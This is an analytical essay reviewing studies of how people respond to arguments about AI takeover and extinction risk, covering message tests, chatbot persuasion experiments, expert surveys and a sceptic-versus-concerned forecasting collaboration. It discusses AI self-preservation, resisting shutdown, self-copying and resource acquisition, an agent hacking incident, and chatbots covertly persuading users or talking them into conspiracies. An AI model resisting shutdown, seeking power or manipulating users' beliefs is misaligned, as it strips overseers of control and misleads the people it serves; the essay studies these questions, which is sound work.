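Campaigners usually want people to do something, such as sign a petition or write to a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the best and worst in each set.

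Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so an aversion to hearing about mass death doesn't fully explain why existential risk did badly.

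The method ranks the messages against each other, so it doesn't show how strongly any of them would move people. Someone who would protest after reading any of the 18 messages and someone who would ignore them all both have to pick a worst one. People were also predicting their own behaviour, which they often do badly, and nobody had to sign anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could sharply lower a theme's average, as a line about a therapist chatbot did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues ran the test in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon's posts made extinction headline news, so the order might be different now.

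Still, the result agrees with *The Argument*'s finding that people who think extinction likely hardly ever make AI a top political issue. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations:

- **People avoid thinking about death.** A reminder of it can make them cling to what they already believe.
- **People underestimate growth that keeps doubling.** Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and the length doubles every six months. In two years it will manage 16-hour tasks, but someone who pictures steady growth of an hour every six months will guess five.
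- **People engage most with what resembles their own lives.** A parent can picture a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Psychologists have studied all three in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these affect people's reactions to AI. A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on any of them, is that believing in the danger isn't enough to make someone sign a petition. They also have to think a petition might help and be willing to spend the time. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 40% believe in the danger, a fifth of those think a petition would help, and half of those are willing to spend the time. Then 40 people sign. If a film raises belief to 50% and changes nothing else, 50 people sign, so a rise of ten percentage points in belief increases the share who sign by only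 one point.

On this account, a campaign might do better to tell people who are already worried what they can usefully do. Messages about jobs may succeed partly because people know what a law protecting workers would look like. But in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people who worried about losing their jobs rarely thought of politics as the answer. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

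### Would a conversation work better?

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a person's particular objection. If someone says that people could just unplug a dangerous AI, the chatbot can reply to that and skip the parts of the argument the person already accepts.

Experiments on other subjects give mixed evidence on whether conversation persuades people more than a written argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. The conversations changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model did. But PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment by Argyle et al. (2025) in which tailored messages and debates with a chatbot did no better than one basic argument. Argyle et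 al. had checked that every version used the same facts and claims. So conversation may help mainly when it lets the chatbot bring in more facts, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

*Just the Facts* (2026), which examines how chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories, may be the best study to copy when testing arguments about AI takeover. Some participants discuss their belief with a chatbot that offers reasons and evidence. Others get a single tailored message, hear in advance that the chatbot will try to change their minds, or have a conversation about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs. Comparing these groups shows whether the facts, the dialogue or the chatbot's apparent neutrality reduces belief. The last group serves as a control, which most tests of AI warnings lack.

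Campaigners have built a chatbot that argues for taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Its developer, Mikhail Samin, discusses it in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk" means existential risk). Users can rate how far it changed their minds, but Samin concedes that those who do may not be typical. Some gave it zero because they already agreed, and some AI safety researchers gave it good marks, though he presumes it hadn't changed their minds. He could learn much more by assigning half his visitors to an unrelated conversation and asking both halves the same question a month later.

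### How long do the effects last?

The tests of AI warnings measured people's views within minutes of the warning or, at Harvard, at the end of the evening. Experiments on other topics suggest that much of the change in views would have disappeared within weeks.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, chatbot conversations | Set at 100% | 36–42% after a month |
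| *AI out-persuades expert humans*, AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans*, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to detect |

The figures for people come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which also tested whether talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser made people more generous to a charity. Four and a half months later, participants faced a new decision about donating, and there was no detectable difference between those who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a fundraiser.

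The Existential Risk Observatory expected about half of its effect to last, which would reduce its 6.8-point rise to 3.4 points. At the rates in the table, between about 0.4 and 2.9 points would remain. Changes in views on AI takeover might last longer than this, since many people have never thought about it and may have no settled opinion to return to. They might equally fade faster if nothing in people's daily lives reminds them of it. Researchers could find out by contacting the same participants again.

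### Would it work outside an experiment?

People in experiments read what researchers show them, but at home they can scroll past it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used chatbots for eight weeks. Some of them had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which had little effect on their views. Because a chatbot can't force people to discuss politics, the paper argues that survey experiments probably overstate how persuasive chatbots are in ordinary life.

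The same is probably true of warnings about AI, and the warnings people meet in real life often contain no argument. In November 2026, MIRI launched a publicity campaign with a video it meant to show in cinemas. In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*rcc's Shortform*, 2026), rcc complained that the video calls superintelligence a threat to everything we love without defining the term or explaining why it is a threat. If that is right, a cinema audience would get something closer to Hoes and Gilardi's headlines than to the evening at Harvard.

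On the other hand, no experiment reproduces the effect of years of news or of hearing about AI from friends. The Observatory has asked Americans four times to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share who named AI or something like it was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Each figure comes from a few hundred people on Prolific, and Otto calls the method rough because some participants don't take the question seriously. But a rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be chance, and it can't come from wanting to please the researchers, since people answered before seeing any warning. The rise took years of news about increasingly capable AI, though, and we can't tell from the survey how much of it came from the warnings and how much from using ChatGPT.

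### Does persuasion show that the argument is sound?

If a perfect experiment found that an hour with the takeover argument doubled people's estimates of the risk for years, the result would matter to campaigners but would be little evidence about whether AI will take over. Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that they can talk people into them too. If a method persuades people of false claims about as well as true ones, its success isn't evidence that a claim is true.

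Kestin and Soares suggest that their audience was really updating its beliefs, because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. But people who fall for a bad argument often become more confident too. People also found AI Impacts' dummy argument, a paragraph about music, roughly as compelling as most of the reasons to fear extinction, which is another reason for caution.

An argument's failure to persuade people is equally weak evidence that it is wrong. Many nineteenth-century doctors, for example, ignored good evidence that they should wash their hands. Existential risk came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test because people said it wouldn't move them to act, which has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

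Researchers could learn more by measuring people's reasoning as well as their conclusions. Nearly all of these studies asked for one overall rating or probability, so they can't show which part of the argument people accepted. A person might raise their estimate because they now see why an AI would resist being switched off, or because the speaker seemed clever and frightened. Researchers could ask about each of the five steps before and after people hear the argument, and test whether they understood each step. If people changed their minds mainly about steps they could explain, and kept their new views after hearing the best objections, that would show they had weighed the argument, though whether the steps are true would still depend on evidence about AI.

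## Why do people who hear the same argument disagree?

After hearing the same talk and discussion at Harvard, some people raised their estimates of the risk, a few lowered them, and most left them unchanged. People may react differently because they picture AI differently, know different amounts about it, or trust different messengers. Political loyalty and broader views about how quickly the world can change may also matter. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small groups of experts and forecasters, so it is a weak guide to the general public.

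### Tool or agent?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field turned common objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers into nine statements, which the experts rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average rating. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

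| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
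| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Experts who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that the risks were overstated. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". Experts who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry, which he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These views were also linked to whether people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the statement that people could always turn AI off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

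These are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Of the experts, 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field treated two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

Safety researchers and academics disagreed much more about whether people can control AI than about what AI is. Their average answers were about half a point apart on whether future AIs will be tools, but more than a point and a half apart on whether people can always turn them off. An expert can evidently expect AI to have its own goals and still believe people can always turn it off.

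The safety researchers' averages come from very few people. Only about 10% of the experts Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship in which he carried out the survey. Their averages fit a group of just seven. If there were seven, an average of 1.29 means their scores added up to nine, so at least five of them must have chosen 1, "strongly disagree", when asked whether people can always turn AI off. Since most of them were in the same programme, they may well have learned the same arguments from each other.

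A correlation also doesn't show that seeing AI as an agent makes people worry about it. People who already fear AI might come to see it as an agent, or people might pick up both beliefs from colleagues. The survey predates the AI agents of 2026, which may have made the view of AI as a tool less common.

Koçak and colleagues found a similar division, which they call "design versus emergence", among podcast guests. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers can design and control, while pessimists see a process whose abilities and failures people can't fully foresee. Yann LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of serious bugs for a century or more while rewriting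 itself. People survive the spam that gets through and can then improve the filter, so LeCun's comparison holds only if people can also recover from AI's failures. He and Yampolskiy disagree about whether they can.

### Could a short text change the picture?

Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts, and the experts rated the nine statements before and after reading it. One text, by Stuart Russell, the AI researcher behind the cancer-cure scenario, summarised the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another was an essay by Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

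The experts' concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing of the four. Field suggests their views barely changed because they held settled worldviews, and perhaps because they were defensive.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to reliably measure the effect of their headlines, which raised ratings by about 0.28 on a five-point scale. Field would probably have missed an effect of that size, so his result is consistent with experts being either unmoved or modestly persuaded.

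### Does the public divide in the same way?

People readily see minds in machines. In the 1960s, a simple chatbot called ELIZA impressed users by imitating a therapist. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later named this tendency the "ELIZA effect". In a review of later research, Anthis and colleagues report that people place most AI systems within a fairly narrow range on a scale of minds that includes rocks and humans, though they do distinguish between systems.

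Psychologists often separate agency, the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to feel. The takeover argument depends only on AI having agency. People who assume the two always go together may reject the argument because a computer obviously isn't angry or afraid, while those who think AI can plan without feeling don't have that reason to reject it. This difference could explain a good deal of public doubt. But research on how people see AI has mostly covered trust, warmth, competence and moral standing, so the link between seeing agency in AI and fearing a takeover is plausible but untested.

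Limited evidence suggests that the link is weaker among the public than among experts. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, describing AI in human-like terms made little or no difference to people's fear of losing control. In AI Impacts' poll, arguments about dangerous new agents persuaded people less than arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control. This evidence is indirect, because neither study directly changed whether people thought AI had goals.

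Researchers could easily run a better test. In some existing experiments, they introduced a chatbot to users as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, and measured how warm and competent it seemed. They could instead describe the same AI to one group as stopping after each task, and to another as pursuing a goal from one task to the next, then ask both groups how likely a takeover is. If people worry because of how they picture AI, the second group should think a takeover is more likely.

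### Do doubters know less?

Many AI experts know little about AI safety. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Those who knew AI safety terms were less likely to hold the tool view. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

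Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. However, the safety researchers account for part of the gap. If 23% of his respondents knew about scalable oversight, that is about 26 people, and about four of them agreed with the off-switch statement. Judging by their average, none of the seven safety researchers can have agreed. If all seven were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed from 15% to about 21%. That is still well below 41%, but the difference is only a few people.

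Here too, it is unclear whether learning about AI safety makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers had gaps in their knowledge too, and knew slightly less than other experts about some standard machine-learning methods. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had heard about the subject and how high they rated the risk before the talk.

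Members of the public may instead doubt the danger because they expect AI to improve slowly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which describes a regular survey of AI forecasts, experts predict much faster progress than the public does. That could make "not yet" seem more reasonable to the public than to experts. Expectations about speed can't explain why experts disagree with each other, since computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy made broadly similar predictions.

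### Eight weeks of discussion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether well-informed sceptics become more worried after hearing the best arguments at length, as they should if doubt comes mainly from ignorance. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 sceptics had earlier put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

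For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

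| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
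| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them were responding less to the sceptics than to politicians and the public, who had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups kept disagreeing. In a final survey, each side's account of the other's best arguments closely matched what the other side had written. For example, the concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group considered alignment an unsolved technical problem. Still, some people felt that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without understanding it deeply.

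This is good evidence that a person can study the case for AI risk carefully and remain unconvinced. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who reasoned well and worked well with others. Few people who dismiss AI takeover have spent 80 hours on the subject, so ignorance could still explain much of the public's doubt.

The sceptics' low forecasts are also easy to misread, because the study defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population very small or extremely poor for at least a million years. An AI that took permanent control but left billions of people in reasonable comfort wouldn't count. The median sceptic expected AI to have at least as much power over humans by 2450 as humans had over other species in 2023. People might welcome this, so it isn't necessarily a takeover, but it is very different from expecting AI to always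 be a harmless tool.

Many sceptics didn't regard the risk as negligible. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. So two people can disagree widely about the probability and still agree that the risk calls for action.

### What would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement, most of which would have answers by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each question, people estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how high they would consider the risk of catastrophe if the answer were yes.

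One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Forecasts by two participants, identified by the pseudonyms Flint and Riley, show how much the answer would matter to them.

| | Flint (sceptic) | Riley (concerned) |
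|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 1% | 55% |
| Risk of catastrophe, current forecast | 1.1% | 30% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 1.3% | 35% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 1.1% | 23.9% |

A reassuring result would bring Riley somewhat closer to Flint's view, but an alarming one would hardly change Flint's. Learning the answer to this question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides.

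Part of the reason is that a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also expect to become much more worried. A 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% would account for the whole 0.1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The year 2030 is also a long way from 2100, and the participants may have missed better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a different way of finding such questions. They asked experts to draw branching diagrams of events that would make a later catastrophe more or less likely.

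The two sides were also waiting for different evidence. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about deadly new technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which was at least a step towards such a demonstration. It would be useful to know what the same 11 sceptics made of it.

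People may not be good at predicting what would change their minds, though. One question was about two separate incidents by 2030 in which AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, such incidents looked like one of the strongest reasons to worry more. When they spent an hour, the median participant thought they would make a later catastrophe less likely. Individual answers ranged from a 6% to a 90% chance of catastrophe.

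### Whose change of mind would count?

Participants in the study answered two questions that bear directly on trust: what they would think if superforecasters had changed their minds about AI risk by 2030, and what they would think if alignment researchers had. The table shows how much a participant would learn from each piece of news, as a share of what they would learn from an infallible oracle who revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

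| News by 2030 | Value to the median sceptic | Value to the median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters have changed their minds | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers have changed their minds | 0% | 2.43% |

The question about superforecasters was the most valuable one to the sceptics, and the question about alignment researchers was the second most valuable to the concerned group. Each side would learn much more from a change of mind among people who reason as it does than from one among people who don't. The percentages are small, as they were for nearly every other question.

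Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to have seen a change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than to have been showing blind loyalty. When someone suddenly becomes worried, you have more reason to assume they have learned something if you respect their judgement than if you consider them gullible.

People who trust an expert to different degrees can therefore hear the same warning, reason correctly, and still disagree. Someone who thinks the expert is more likely to give the warning if the danger is real should become more worried, while someone who thinks the expert would give it either way should not.

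It is less certain whether trust works this way in the wider public. The Existential Risk Observatory found that trusted news outlets raised concern more, and Engagious found that AI executives' warnings failed to convince conservatives, but in both cases the messages differed in content as well as source. Distrust also doesn't always lead to doubt. Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet most are worried about AI.

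### Party loyalty

Trust could also explain why American liberals and conservatives have begun to divide over AI. Most voters have no time to study the takeover argument, so they may take cues from public figures they trust, such as Trump, who has called the risk a "hoax".

The timing supports a political explanation better than one based on lasting values. The gap opened within three years, and people's basic moral outlook rarely changes that quickly. Something else must have changed, such as who was giving the warnings, who was in power or what AI could do.

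Trump's remark can't have started the division, because polls had found Democrats more worried since the spring. In YouGov's figures, conservatives' fear hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, while liberals' fear rose sharply. So an explanation has to cover why liberals became more afraid, not only why conservatives dismiss the danger. One guess is that liberals came to associate AI companies with a president they oppose.

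Researchers could test whether the messenger affects people's response by showing them the same warning and attributing it to the Republican senator Ted Cruz, to Dario Amodei or to nobody. If elite cues matter, Republicans should respond more strongly when the warning is attributed to Cruz. Until someone runs a test like this, party loyalty remains a plausible explanation for the gap.

Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity and values. These would be harder to resolve, because people can use evidence to improve a forecast but not to decide which side they belong to. They found that values accounted for only about 11% of the root disagreements over existential risk in podcasts released up to March 2026. If the same analysis of later episodes showed a much higher share, the debate would probably be hardening.

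### How fast can the world change?

Many of the disagreements in the adversarial collaboration were about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future usually turn out wrong. One sceptic compared the concerned group's scenarios to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. The concerned group started from what happened to other species as humans spread across the continents, where many large mammals died out.

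Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would be gone by 2100, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would do well alongside something much more intelligent.

One concerned participant, under the pseudonym Teshi, noticed that the two groups even did their sums differently. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. An invented example shows how much this matters:

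- **Starting from survival:** If four things must all go wrong, and each has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.
- **Starting from catastrophe:** If three things must all go right, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe.

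None of these estimates looks extreme, yet one total is about 170 times the other. Neither list is automatically right. A person could check their own estimate by calculating it both ways. If the answers were far apart, at least one list would be wrong or incomplete.

The groups also disagreed about how much a theoretical argument can prove. The concerned participants were willing to follow several steps of logic to a conclusion nobody had observed, while the sceptics wanted to see real AI systems behave dangerously first. Some experts in Field's survey had the same reaction to what they had read, and one complained that it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

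Rosenberg and colleagues don't know where these outlooks come from, but they suggest professional training, social incentives and personality as possible sources. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and emailed a great deal, which might mean they were more conscientious, but personality still needs proper study. General outlook therefore describes the disagreement among these 22 people well but only partly explains it.

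It might help to know which outlook produces better forecasts. The sceptics had come from a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of those questions had known answers.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. But clean technology progressed more slowly than either group expected, and there the superforecasters came closer. By 2024, machines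 were removing only 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year. The median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters didn't hold noticeably different views about long-term risks. The superforecasters' mistakes are a good reason to doubt their sense of how fast AI improves, but much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.
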